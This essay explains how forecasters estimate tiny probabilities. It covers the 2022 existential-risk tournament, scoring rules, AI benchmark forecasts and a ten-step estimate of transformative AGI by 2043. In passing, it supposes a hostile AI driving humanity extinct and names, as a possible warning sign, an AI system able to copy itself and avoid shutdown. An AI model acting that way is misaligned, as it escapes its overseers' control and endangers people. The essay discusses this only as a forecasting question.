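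Although satellite operators have a good theory and many encounters to learn from, a tiny collision probability can be nearly useless if the tracking is poor. One way to check is to calculate how the probability might change with better data. Making the forecast for 2024 YR4 32 times more precise reduced its chance of hitting the Moon from about 4% to almost zero. For the two satellites with a kilometre of tracking error, the same improvement could raise the chance of a collision from 0.8% to 25%.

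## Asking people for the probability of human extinction

Human extinction has never happened, so its probability can't be estimated from past frequency. There is also no well-tested theory for estimating it from more ordinary events, as the theory of gravity allows for harmless and dangerous asteroids. Researchers therefore ask people for their probabilities and combine the answers, a method called *expert elicitation*. The largest attempt to apply it to extinction was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022.

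### The 2022 tournament

The tournament ran from June to October and had 169 participants. According to Morris (2023), in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, 89 of them were *superforecasters*, people selected for their accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments. Most questions in those earlier tournaments were about events up to two years ahead. The other 80 participants were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats or existential risk in general.

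Participants forecast in four stages, first alone and then in teams, where they wrote out their reasons and tried to persuade each other. The organisers offered prizes for good explanations. They could score forecasts about the next few years against what happened, but for extinction by 2100 they rewarded participants for predicting what other participants would say.

"Extinction" meant a world population below 5,000, and "catastrophe" meant that more than a tenth of humanity died within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* gives the main results, and the table adds the medians for AI and nuclear war. The experts in those two rows are specialists in that particular risk.

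| Event by 2100 | Median superforecaster | Median expert |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| Extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.074% | 0.55% |

For shorter periods, the superforecasters gave much lower probabilities. Their median estimate for extinction caused by AI by 2030 was one in a million, while the AI experts' median was one in 5,000.

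The experts weren't a random sample of specialists. About 42% of them, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meetup of effective altruism, a movement whose members have long been interested in extinction. According to a comment under the announcement, 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. People who will spend months on a tournament about human extinction may well think it more likely than their colleagues do, though nobody has measured how much difference this made.

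### From zero to 96%

The medians don't show how widely participants disagreed. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* (Grilo, 2024) converts each participant's answer into a risk per year. Converted back into the risk of extinction by 2100, the answers above zero range from one in 100 billion to 96%. Without the top and bottom 5%, they range from about one in 100,000 to 49%.

The answers are so far apart that the choice of average matters a great deal. The ordinary average of the annual risks implies a 12% chance of extinction by 2100, while the geometric mean implies about 1%. Rasmussen's reactor team faced the same choice with its control rods and had no better evidence to guide it.

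Five of the 157 participants in this analysis put the chance of extinction at exactly zero, all of them superforecasters. For extinction caused by AI, seven of 163 said zero, including six superforecasters. Grilo excludes these answers from his averages as unreasonable, but supposes that the forecasters meant an astronomically low probability. He is probably right. A literal zero would mean that humanity was certain to survive even if the forecaster's reasoning were wrong, and under Bayes' theorem no evidence could ever raise it.

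### Months of argument

The organisers had expected debate to bring the two groups closer. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that after four months neither group had materially changed the other's views. They would find this puzzling if the participants had weighed evidence as Bayes' theorem requires. It is less puzzling if people were looking for evidence that confirmed their views, on a question where any embarrassing feedback was decades away.

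Some participants gave more ordinary explanations. One spent about 90 minutes on a single forecast about pandemics and then waited so long for comments that he forgot his reasoning. Another doubted that anyone could settle such complicated questions in written comments.

The Forecasting Research Institute dealt with some of these complaints in a follow-up study in 2023. It brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters, for eight weeks of reading, online discussion and video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant 31. By the end, each side could summarise the other's arguments well. The sceptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe (extinction or a permanent collapse) caused by AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%.

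The two groups agreed on more than these figures suggest. Both thought it about 90% likely that AI would surpass people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. The sceptics put the chance of a broader set of very bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years at 30%, and the worried group put it at 40%. But the sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. Their median date for AI displacing humans as the main force in the world was 2450, and the other group's was 2045.

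So the sceptics' 0.12% relied heavily on one view of how fast things change. A sceptic who accepts that the risk would be 20% if the worried group were right can give that group at most a 0.6% chance of being right:

0.0012 / 0.20 = 0.006

If a sceptic gave the worried group even a 5% chance of being right, her overall probability of extinction would be at least 1%. A worried participant who gave the sceptics the same chance would only move from 20% to about 19%. Neither group had shown the other to be wrong, and 0.6% is a very low probability that 11 people who had studied the question for weeks were right.

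### One in 20 or one in 15 million

The institute also surveyed 912 college graduates. When asked for a percentage, they gave a median of 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI.

In a follow-up survey, the institute first showed people from the same sample ten reference probabilities, including 1 in 2 for a coin landing tails, 1 in 300,000 for dying from lightning over a lifetime, and 1 in 10 million for a random newborn becoming US president. It then asked them to fill in X in "a 1-in-X chance". The median was 1 in 15 million for extinction and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI. These were lower than the medians in the earlier survey by factors of 750,000 and 600,000, respectively.

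The switch from percentages to odds and the list of rare events were introduced together, so it is unclear which one caused the drop. Percentages may make people think of numbers between 1 and 99, so that someone who considers extinction extremely unlikely writes 1%. Or the list of rare events may have lowered the answers. In the discussion under the Forecasting Research Institute announcement, one reader proposed separating the two effects by showing some people the rare events as percentages and others a list of everyday events as odds, such as the lifetime odds of about 1 in 100 of dying in a car accident.

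Until someone runs that test, neither median is a good measure of what the public believes. People with a definite view about a probability don't change it by a factor of 750,000 because of the wording. The second median also implies that a person is 50 times more likely to be killed by lightning than humanity is to go extinct this century, and few respondents can have had a reason for that ratio.

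The follow-up covered only the public, so its implications for the experts are uncertain. An employee of the institute, commenting in a personal capacity, said the size of the effect had surprised the team. He expected it to be smaller in the tournament, because most experts had already formed considered views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. This is plausible, but an effect much smaller than a factor of 750,000 would still matter. If asking for odds lowered the superforecasters' answers by a factor of 1,000, their median for extinction would be one in 100,000 instead of 1%.

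The tournament may also have raised people's answers. Its background notes on AI listed seven earlier estimates of the risk, four of which were exactly 5%. Reading those notes could partly explain the AI experts' median of 3%, although some of the earlier estimates came from surveys of similar people, who would be expected to give similar answers anyway.

### Scores that hardly change

Forecasting tournaments usually keep people honest with a *proper scoring rule*, under which a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating her real probability. Let q be the probability she gave to whatever happened. The two common rules are

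Log score = ln(q), where higher is better

Brier score = (1 − q)², where lower is better

Suppose one forecaster gives extinction a chance of one in 1,000 and another gives it one in a million:

| | Says 1 in 1,000 | Says 1 in a million | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log score if humanity survives | −0.001 | −0.000001 | 0.001 |
| Brier score if humanity survives | 0.000001 | 0.000000000001 | 0.000001 |
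| Log score if it doesn't | −6.9 | −13.8 | 6.9 |
| Brier score if it doesn't | 0.998 | 0.999998 | 0.002 |

If humanity survives, a forecaster who put the probability of extinction at one in a million beats one who put it at one in 1,000 by 0.001 on the log score and by a millionth on the Brier score. On an ordinary question, saying 71% instead of 70% for something that happens improves the log score by 0.014, which is 14 times the difference in log score between the two extinction forecasts.

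The larger differences in the bottom two rows don't help either, because nobody would be left to calculate them. A forecaster who cares only about the score they could actually receive should answer zero, which earns a perfect score under both rules if humanity survives.

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, recommend the log score for rare events. (Their version of the Brier score is twice as large, which doubles the Brier differences above.) If an event that a forecaster called impossible happens, she can recover under the Brier score, but the log score gives her minus infinity. This usefully discourages forecasters from giving probabilities that are too low for unlikely events that people survive. Suppose 1,000 separate events each have a one-in-1,000 chance. Compared with a forecaster who gives that probability, one who says one in a million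 every time gains about one point in total if none occurs, and loses about seven points for each one that does.

For extinction itself, they propose *reciprocal scoring*, the method that the tournament used. The organisers divide skilled forecasters into separate teams and ask each team to predict the median of the other's answers, so everyone can have a score within days. If the teams can't collude and expect each other to work hard, each team's best strategy should be to look for the true answer, because the other team will be looking for it too.

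The three authors acknowledge that the teams may share a misconception, in which case they will predict each other perfectly and both be wrong. The participants who were best at predicting others' answers in the tournament gave lower probabilities of extinction. Their skill at this is some evidence of good judgment, but it directly shows only that they understood the other participants.

Some scholars would penalise underestimates of extinction risk more than overestimates, because underestimates are more dangerous. Karger and colleagues object that this would mix accuracy with advocacy. They argue that if officials ignore any risk below 1%, researchers should teach them not to, rather than inflate the forecasts. The objection is a good one even for somebody who cares only about preventing extinction, because readers who know that forecasters had a reason to exaggerate will discount their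 numbers.

### Better ways to ask

Morris describes the institute's plans to test whether people can estimate tiny probabilities. Some advocates of precaution argue that if forecasters can't tell 0.001% from 0.000001%, society should treat a 0.000001% chance of catastrophe as if it were 0.001%. The institute proposed to check whether forecasters contradict themselves, and to have them forecast events in simulated worlds, where researchers know the true probabilities.

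Another method being tried out was to ask people whether extinction is more or less likely than a known risk, such as death from lightning, instead of asking them for a number outright. One reader suggested asking first for the order of magnitude (between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, say) and then narrowing it down. Comparisons only work if people have a feeling for the known risk, and the public survey suggests that the choice of known risks may influence the answer. Researchers could check this by giving different people different lists of risks.

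Consistency checks catch another kind of error. Participants remembered seeing tournament forecasts that gave an event a higher chance of happening by 2030 than by 2050, which is impossible. A subtler mistake is to give the parts of a risk a higher total probability than the whole. An organiser can show people what their answers imply and let them revise. For example, someone who gives biological extinction a 1% chance and extinction from natural pandemics 0.8% is implying that natural pandemics account for 80% of the biological risk, which she may not have intended.

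Answers can also contradict the historical record. The top 5% of the nonzero answers about extinction from natural causes other than disease imply a risk of at least one in 7,750 a year. Our species has existed for about 300,000 years, and its chance of surviving that long at a constant risk that high would be below one in 10^16. Tegmark and Bostrom's point about survivors weakens this check, since only a surviving species can perform it. But other mammal species, whose extinctions we can observe, typically last around a million years, which also suggests a far lower natural risk.

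*Decomposition* means splitting a hard question into easier ones. In a comment on the institute's plans, Grilo suspects that people asked about extinction are really thinking of disasters that kill 99% to 99.99% of humanity. A disaster would have to kill 99.99994% to leave fewer than 5,000 people alive. He suggests asking about the stages in between.

The superforecasters' medians show why this might matter. They gave catastrophe a 9% chance and extinction 1%, which implies that roughly one catastrophe in nine would end in extinction. A catastrophe that only just qualifies leaves about 7 billion people alive, and the population would then have to shrink tenfold about six times over. For one in nine to get that far, each tenfold reduction must have about a 70% chance of leading to the next. A forecaster who thought 20% more realistic would get

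0.09 × 0.2⁶ ≈ 0.000006

or about six in a million, instead of 1%. The lower figure isn't necessarily better. A hostile AI might keep going until nobody was left, in which case the later stages would be almost certain once the first had happened. The benefit of decomposition is that people have to say which kind of disaster they have in mind.

The *Delphi method*, developed at the RAND Corporation in the 1950s, is a way of organising a group's discussion. Experts answer anonymously, read a summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and then revise their own, usually over several rounds. Anonymity makes it easier to disagree with a famous colleague. Combining the answers also helps. On the tournament questions with known outcomes, the median forecast was clearly more accurate than a typical individual's. But a median doesn't remove an error that everyone shares, and experts may converge only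 because they want to fit in.

The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a way to give some experts more weight than others. The organisers include test questions from the same field, to which they know the answers and the experts don't. For each question, an expert gives a range that she is 90% sure contains the answer. Experts get more weight if about 90% of their ranges contain the answers, and if their ranges are narrower. An expert who misses on six of ten questions gets almost no weight, because a well-calibrated expert would miss on six or more only about once in 7,000 attempts.

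Giving more weight to forecasters who do well on test questions works when those questions require the same skill as the real one. Nobody has been able to show that this is true for extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares participants' accuracy on 38 resolved tournament questions with their estimates of long-term risk. The correlations were all close to zero, so favoring the more accurate participants would hardly change the estimated probability of extinction. The post lists methods for improving low-probability forecasts as future work.

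Elicitation can also supply the inputs to the formula for a fallible argument. Some AI developers write *safety cases*, structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. Suppose such a case depends on ten claims, and reviewers are 99% sure of each one, assuming that the earlier ones hold. They should be only about 90% sure of the whole case. If they also give serious harm a 1% chance if the case fails, the overall probability of serious harm is at least about one in 1,000.

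### Taleb against Tetlock

Nassim Taleb, a critic of the use of normal curves in finance, thinks forecasting tournaments are the wrong tool for extreme events. Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose research identified the superforecasters, defends the tournaments. In 2022 Taleb and his co-authors called the superforecasting programme a "masquerade" that assessed extreme risks with "sports-like tournaments" instead of extreme value theory.

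Tetlock, Lu and Mellers, in *False Dichotomy Alert*, reply that this was never its purpose. An American intelligence agency paid for tournaments to help analysts answer questions about the near future, and the organisers deliberately chose events with a chance of between 10% and 90%. On those questions the superforecasters did much better than their rivals. Tetlock and his colleagues concede that there are sound statistical reasons to expect this advantage to shrink towards zero as events get rarer, but add that nobody knows how rare an event has to be before the advantage disappears.

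Their own illustration can show how fast this might happen. They estimate that if superforecasters set off an alarm often enough to catch half of the events that do occur, they will also set it off for 16% of the events that don't. For ordinary forecasters, the second figure is 31%. If an event has a 20% chance of happening, an alarm from superforecasters raises its probability to 44% and one from ordinary forecasters raises it to 29%, a difference that could easily change a decision. If the event starts at one in a million, the alarm raises it to about three in a million with superforecasters and slightly under two in a million with ordinary forecasters, and hardly anyone would act differently on those two numbers.

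Tetlock's side also has a strong argument, which is that someone has to decide which warnings of disaster are frivolous. Taleb and his co-authors accept that some are. Without a judgment of probability, anyone with a frightening story could veto any technology, including genetically modified crops and the Large Hadron Collider. Taleb and Tetlock tried to write a joint paper in 2013. According to Karger and colleagues, the attempt failed partly because Tetlock didn't accept "anti-fragility", Taleb's idea of strengthening institutions against extreme shocks, as a substitute for estimating probabilities. Protecting institutions against every extreme shock would be very expensive, so governments have to choose between threats.

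Tetlock is right that people who take precautions rely on probabilities, whether they state them or not. But the available numbers may still be inaccurate, and the public survey gives Taleb's side good reason to doubt them.

Tetlock and his colleagues hope to avoid the problem by forecasting early warnings, which happen often enough for the forecasts to be scored. They ask what a prudent president would have done in the autumn of 2019 if briefings had raised the estimated chance of a pandemic in 2020 from 1% to 10%. For extinction, good warning signs have been hard to find. In the tournament, people who disagreed strongly about the long-term risk often made similar forecasts for the next few years. The 22 participants in the follow-up study spent weeks looking for questions that would be answered by 2030 and would settle their argument about AI. One of the best they found was whether independent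 evaluators would discover that an AI system could copy itself and avoid being shut down, and they expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap between them.

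## AI milestones that forecasters thought unlikely

Some of the questions in the 2022 tournament were about the next few years, and by mid-2025 the answers to 38 of the 172 were known. Four of these asked how well AI systems would do on particular tests. MATH is a set of competition problems for school students, MMLU is a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, and QuALITY tests the understanding of long passages. The fourth question asked when an AI system would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. AI progressed faster than either group expected on all four, and the Forecasting Research Institute reports how likely each group had thought the actual outcomes:

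| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

According to Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren't Impressed*, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced in July 2025 that a model had solved five of the six Olympiad problems, enough for an unofficial gold medal. Shortly before the contest, Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities?* noted that no AI system had yet reached that score.

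A team of three at OpenAI began its attempt only a few months earlier, as a "long bet", according to Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?* Nobody could have known about that project in 2022. But two companies succeeded at the same contest, so the result probably didn't depend on one lucky project.

If forecasters give an event a 2.3% chance and it happens, that alone is weak evidence that their forecast was wrong. If each of the 38 questions had an independent 2.3% chance of a surprise like this one, there would be a 59% chance of at least one. Four misses in the same direction are stronger evidence, but it isn't obvious how much stronger.

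### Multiplying the four probabilities

Multiplying each group's four probabilities, as if the outcomes were independent, gives:

Superforecasters: 0.093 × 0.072 × 0.201 × 0.023 ≈ 0.00003

Experts: 0.214 × 0.25 × 0.435 × 0.086 ≈ 0.002

Multiplying each group's probabilities gives about 3 in 100,000 for the superforecasters and 2 in 1,000 for the experts, so the results seem to favour the experts by about 65 to one. No participant stated either figure, and each group's numbers combine different people's answers. Still, anyone who wanted the superforecasters' probability for this run of results might well have multiplied in this way, and would have got a very small probability for something that happened within three years.

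The outcomes were not independent. More computing power and better training methods improve models in general, so scores on many tests rise together. OpenAI's announcement, reproduced in *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*, describes MATH and the Olympiad as stages in the same progression, from problems that take a top human about a minute to problems that take about 100 minutes. A forecaster who misjudged the speed of that progress would tend to be wrong on all four questions at once, just as a shared polling error can make election forecasts wrong in several states.

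In the most extreme case, the least likely outcome happens only when the other three do. The probability of all four is then simply the probability of the Olympiad gold, and the ratio drops to 3.7. For a case in between, suppose that none of the four could happen unless AI progress sped up, and that they were independent if it did. Suppose also that the superforecasters gave a speed-up a 25% chance and the experts gave it 50%. (These two numbers are only for illustration.)

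| Connection between the outcomes | Superforecasters, all four | Experts, all four | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.003% | 0.2% | 65 |
| All need a speed-up | 0.2% | 1.6% | 8 |
| As closely linked as possible | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |

The choice of row can change which group a reader should favour. A reader who began by trusting the superforecasters over the experts by ten to one should now favour the experts by 6.5 to one if the outcomes were independent. If the outcomes were as closely linked as possible, she should still favour the superforecasters by 2.7 to one.

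### What the participants' reasons left out

Each team in the tournament summarized its arguments, and Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* collects the ones about general AI and computing power. These arguments weren't written about the four tests, so they explain the misses only indirectly.

Many teams doubted that making existing systems bigger would keep working. One argued that nobody can predict when a technology's exponential growth will level off. It also compared AI to driverless cars, where the first 90% of the problem took about 10% of the work. Several teams pointed to the poor record of earlier optimists, such as the inventor Ray Kurzweil. These doubts were sensible, since people had been making overconfident predictions about AI for decades.

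The participants had considered the possibility of fast progress but gave it too little weight. One team admitted that most of its members "might drastically underestimate the near-future advances of AI", and another noted that researchers had recently reached milestones sooner than expected.

The superforecasters' forecasts were probably low partly because they expected companies' spending to grow slowly. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* compares their assumptions with those of Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI. The superforecasters assumed that spending would grow by 6% to 11% a year, while Epoch AI assumed 34% to 91%. After three years, spending would be 1.2 to 1.4 times its starting level under the superforecasters' assumption and 2.4 to 7 times under Epoch AI's. The superforecasters also expected algorithms to improve more slowly. If either assumption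 was too low, it would have lowered their forecasts for all four tests.

Hadshar's summary of the ways that AI might speed up also omits training a model to work through a problem for hours, which is what OpenAI's team did. The summary mentions continued scaling, an arms race, and new technology such as quantum computing. The forecasters could only have covered OpenAI's method with a catch-all category for causes they hadn't listed.

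A modest allowance would have been enough. Suppose a superforecaster's reasoning led her to 2.3% for the gold medal, but she thought there was a 10% chance that she had misjudged the speed of progress, in which case a gold medal was as likely as not:

0.9 × 0.023 + 0.1 × 0.5 ≈ 0.07

That is close to the experts' 8.6%. (The organisers asked for overall probabilities, so she may already have made some allowance of this kind.)

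Better forecasts were possible at the time. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, organised forecasts of AI test scores from 2021 to 2023. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that both experts and superforecasters underestimated progress, superforecasters by the widest margins. By the second year the machine-learning researchers had improved, but the superforecasters' forecasts were still too low. In mid-2022 Steinhardt predicted the MATH and MMLU scores for July 2023. The results fell at the 41st and 66th percentiles of his forecasts, both near the middle. However, he was forecasting only a year ahead and had already seen the first year's surprises.

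### Hydrogen, carbon capture and the no-change rule

The tournament's participants weren't pessimistic about technology in general. They expected green hydrogen, which producers make with renewable electricity, to get cheaper than it did, and they expected machines to remove far more carbon dioxide from the air:

| Outcome in 2024 | Superforecasters' median | Experts' median | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
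| Cost of green hydrogen per kilogram | $4.50 | $3.50 | $7.50 |
| Carbon dioxide captured from the air, tonnes a year | 320,000 | 600,000 | 10,000 |

The superforecasters' carbon-capture forecast was 32 times too high, and the experts' was 60 times too high. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology. Their better results on the AI questions may therefore reflect optimism rather than greater forecasting skill.

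Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. Both groups did far better than a sample of the educated public, but individual participants didn't beat either of two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. The median forecast was more accurate than individuals, and there is weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule, but it didn't beat the trend rule.

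The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many of the questions were about quantities that change slowly, or about unlikely events that didn't happen. A forecaster who always predicts that nothing unusual will happen scores well on such questions, but would have failed to predict the Olympiad gold.

Forecasts of AI progress don't always err in the same direction. Open Philanthropy examined an AI tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus by checking where each result fell in the distribution that forecasters had predicted. If they were well calibrated, a tenth of the results should fall in the lowest tenth of the distribution, a tenth in the next, and so on. The results were consistent with that pattern, so there was no evidence that the forecasters underestimated or overestimated progress overall.

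### Newer forecasts, including some that were too fast

The people who took a survey by the newsletter AI Digest were much more optimistic about AI than the superforecasters. Half of the 421 respondents expected machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares their median forecasts for the end of 2025 with the results:

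| Question | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research (1 = human expert baseline) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified, software problems | 88% | 80.9% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
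| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.625% |

The forecasters expected software progress and public concern to grow faster than they did, and cybersecurity progress and revenue to grow more slowly. Some had expected companies not to report high cybersecurity scores because they might attract scrutiny. Part of the revenue error came from an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion. The true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion, but even someone who knew that and expected revenue to triple would have predicted only $19.2 billion.

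The respondents also gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of the chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk from its models from "medium" to "high", which it did. Many had reasoned that models would struggle to invent new threats. But a model could also be rated "high" for giving enough help to people with only basic training, and the respondents underestimated that possibility.

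Faulty tests may partly explain why the respondents' forecast of 88% for the software benchmark was too high. In February 2026, OpenAI audited 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, choosing ones that models often failed, and found faulty tests in at least 59.4% of them, or about a sixth of the whole set. Epoch AI had doubted that faulty problems held down the scores, because earlier analyses put the error rate at 5% to 10%. In June 2026, Epoch AI also addressed errors in 42% of FrontierMath's problems, which makes the close match between forecast and result there less impressive.

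The Forecasting Research Institute now regularly surveys experts, superforecasters and the public, as *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026) concluded from recent test results that the median expert was still substantially underestimating progress. These experts had seen the surprises of the previous three years, but that alone doesn't seem to have corrected the error.

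A later survey, in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, asked about the "time horizon" that the research organisation METR measures. This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that an AI system completes in half of its attempts. METR said in May 2026 that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks, so it may be impossible to score the forecasts properly if progress is fast enough.

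Forecasting has itself become a test for AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that 17 AI entries rank above superforecasters on a preliminary table. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions and so has a commercial interest in the answer, objects in *Not So Fast* that the human scores come from a single exercise in 2024, while the AI systems keep improving. The objection is reasonable, and a new contest in which people and machines answer the same questions at the same time would settle the dispute.

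### The question that closes in 2030

One of the tournament's open questions is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by 2030 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. The superforecasters' median probability was 1% and the AI experts' was 9%, but Hadshar notes that only five AI experts answered.

If Bostrom affirms it, the result will favour the experts' figure by nine to one, but if he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters' by only 0.99/0.91, or about 1.1 to one. The question also depends on one person's judgment, and Bostrom might use a looser definition than most researchers do or decline to comment.

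Knowing that AGI will arrive would settle only part of the disagreement about extinction. After the tournament, participants estimated the risk again, assuming that AGI, which the survey defined as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, arrives by 2070. Hadshar reports that the superforecasters' median for extinction caused by AI by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts' from 2% to 6%. These medians cover only the people who answered the later survey. The experts' median was about nine times the superforecasters' before the assumption and six times after it, so most of the gap came from different views of how dangerous such systems would be.

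## Transformative AI by 2043 at under one percent

In 2023 the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy ran an essay contest on how soon AGI would arrive and how dangerous it would be. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, listed ten things that would all have to happen for a demanding form of AGI to arrive by 2043. They estimated the chance of each and multiplied the estimates to get 0.4%, or one in 250.

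This estimate is 4,000 times as high as the one-in-a-million claim about human-level AI this century, even though it covers only about 20 years. Readers can also check it one step at a time, which they couldn't do with the commenter's number.

### Nearly every task, at human cost

The contest asked about AI that can do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less, which Allyn-Feuer and Sanders call *transformative AGI*. A system that outperformed people at every task wouldn't qualify if it cost $1,000 an hour, nor would one that did office work cheaply but couldn't repair a pipe. They expect early AGI to be expensive and uneven in ability, so they think AI could make enormous progress by 2043 and still not meet the definition.

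They divide the path into ten steps:

| Step | Chance, if the steps above it succeed |
|---|---|
| Researchers invent the necessary algorithms | 60% |
| AI learns new tasks faster than people do | 40% |
| Running the AI costs under $25 an hour for one person's work | 16% |
| Companies build cheap, capable robots in large numbers | 60% |
| Companies vastly expand the production of chips and power | 46% |
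| Regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% |
| AI doesn't itself cause a derailing delay | 90% |
| War doesn't derail progress | 70% |
| A pandemic doesn't derail progress | 90% |
| A severe depression doesn't derail progress | 95% |
| **All ten** | **0.4%** |

The rule for combining them is

P(A and B and C ...) = P(A) × P(B|A) × P(C|A and B) × ...

The 16% for running costs is therefore the chance that AI will be that cheap to run by 2043, given that researchers have already found the algorithms and a way to train them quickly.

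Sanders explained some of the reasoning in the forum discussion of *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*. He thinks researchers will probably find the algorithms, and he calls forecasts above 60% completely reasonable. But 20 years isn't long, easier problems have taken longer, and AI scientists have often been overconfident about the pace of progress. (He adds that other people have been just as overconfident about what AI would never do.)

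On fast learning, Sanders contrasts driving with the game of Go. DeepMind's AlphaZero mastered Go by playing against itself very quickly, which worked because a computer can simulate the game exactly and tell who won. Simulated roads are imperfect, so companies have to drive real cars for millions of miles and pay people to judge the results. If researchers found the right algorithms only in 2038, they would have about four years to teach AI nearly every human job. He struggles to imagine how an AI could become the world's best swimming instructor through practice, since it would have to practise by teaching children.

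The 16% comes from a comparison with the brain. A critic in the discussion takes the paper to mean that imitating one firing of a synapse (a connection between nerve cells) requires one to ten million arithmetic operations. Hardware and software together would have to become at least 100,000 times more cost-efficient to lower the price enough.

Robots are on the list because "nearly all valuable tasks" includes physical ones. Chips and power are on it because doing much of the world's work would require a great many chip factories and power stations, which are slow to build. War has a fairly high estimated chance of interfering, partly because a Chinese invasion of Taiwan would cut off the main source of advanced chips.

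The five possible derailments, which include wars, pandemics, depressions and regulation, lower the estimate less than the other five steps do. There is a 38% chance that none of the derailments happens. The other five steps have a joint probability of only 1.1%, so on these estimates transformative AGI by 2043 would be very unlikely even if derailment were impossible. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put the chance by 2100 at 41%.

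### How far the answer moves

The ten probabilities have a geometric mean of about 58%, which means that ten steps at 58% each would give the same product. Small changes in that average make a large difference to the result, and so does the number of steps:

| Average chance per step | Six steps | Ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.6% | 0.1% |
| 58% | 3.8% | 0.4% |
| 70% | 11.8% | 2.8% |
| 80% | 26.2% | 10.7% |
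| 90% | 53.1% | 34.9% |

Someone who gives each of the ten steps a 70% chance sounds only a little more optimistic than Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, but gets an answer seven times higher. To reach an even chance, she would have to average 93% per step. In the forum discussion, Sanders attributes the low result to humility. He is unsure about every step, and he says "it's precisely our uncertainty about the future" that makes the combined probability small. He thinks his critics are the confident ones, because they need high probabilities for so many steps.

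He has a point about the arithmetic, but 0.4% is still a confident conclusion, since it puts the chance of no transformative AGI by 2043 at 99.6%. As an overall probability, it has to allow for the list being wrong. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that the list misses some path to transformative AGI, and that if it does, the chance of arrival by 2043 is 20%. Then

P = 0.9 × 0.004 + 0.1 × 0.2 ≈ 0.024

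The missing path adds two percentage points, five times the original estimate. To keep the total below the 1% in the title and still allow a 10% chance that the list is bad, she would have to believe that transformative AGI had at most about a 6% chance even with a bad list. That view is possible, but none of the ten steps supports it.

Transformative AGI by 2043 is still unlikely after the correction. Someone deciding whether to expect it in her working life might treat 0.4% and 2.4% the same, though a government planning for a very disruptive technology might not.

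### Six stages for Donald Trump

In August 2015 Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination for president. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, an article on a reference site about mathematics and AI, describes his reasoning. Silver listed six stages Trump would have to survive: the free-for-all, heightened scrutiny, Iowa and New Hampshire, winnowing, delegate accumulation and the endgame. He gave Trump at most a 50% chance at each, and six 50% chances multiplied together come to about 1.6%.

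Other journalists were even more dismissive. Gizmodo reported that on a podcast that month, Katherine Miller of BuzzFeed put Trump's chances at 0% and Silver's colleague Harry Enten said minus 10%.

By late March 2016, Trump had passed four of the six stages. Silver's numbers for the remaining two implied a 25% chance of the nomination, while prediction markets gave Trump 75%. Arbital reasonably notes that 2% may have been defensible at the start. The clearer mistake was to assume that Trump still had only a 50% chance at each remaining stage after passing the first four.

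A small example shows how this happens. Suppose an observer in August 2015 thought there was a 10% chance that Trump had unusually loyal voters, which would give him a 90% chance at each stage. Otherwise she gave him 45% at each. Her chance for the opening stage was 49.5%, so she would have agreed with Silver's 50%. But her chance for all six should have been

0.1 × 0.9⁶ + 0.9 × 0.45⁶ ≈ 0.061

or about 6%, nearly four times what she would get by multiplying six coin tosses. And once Trump had passed four stages, she should have been 64% sure that he had the loyal voters and given him a 59% chance of passing the last two.

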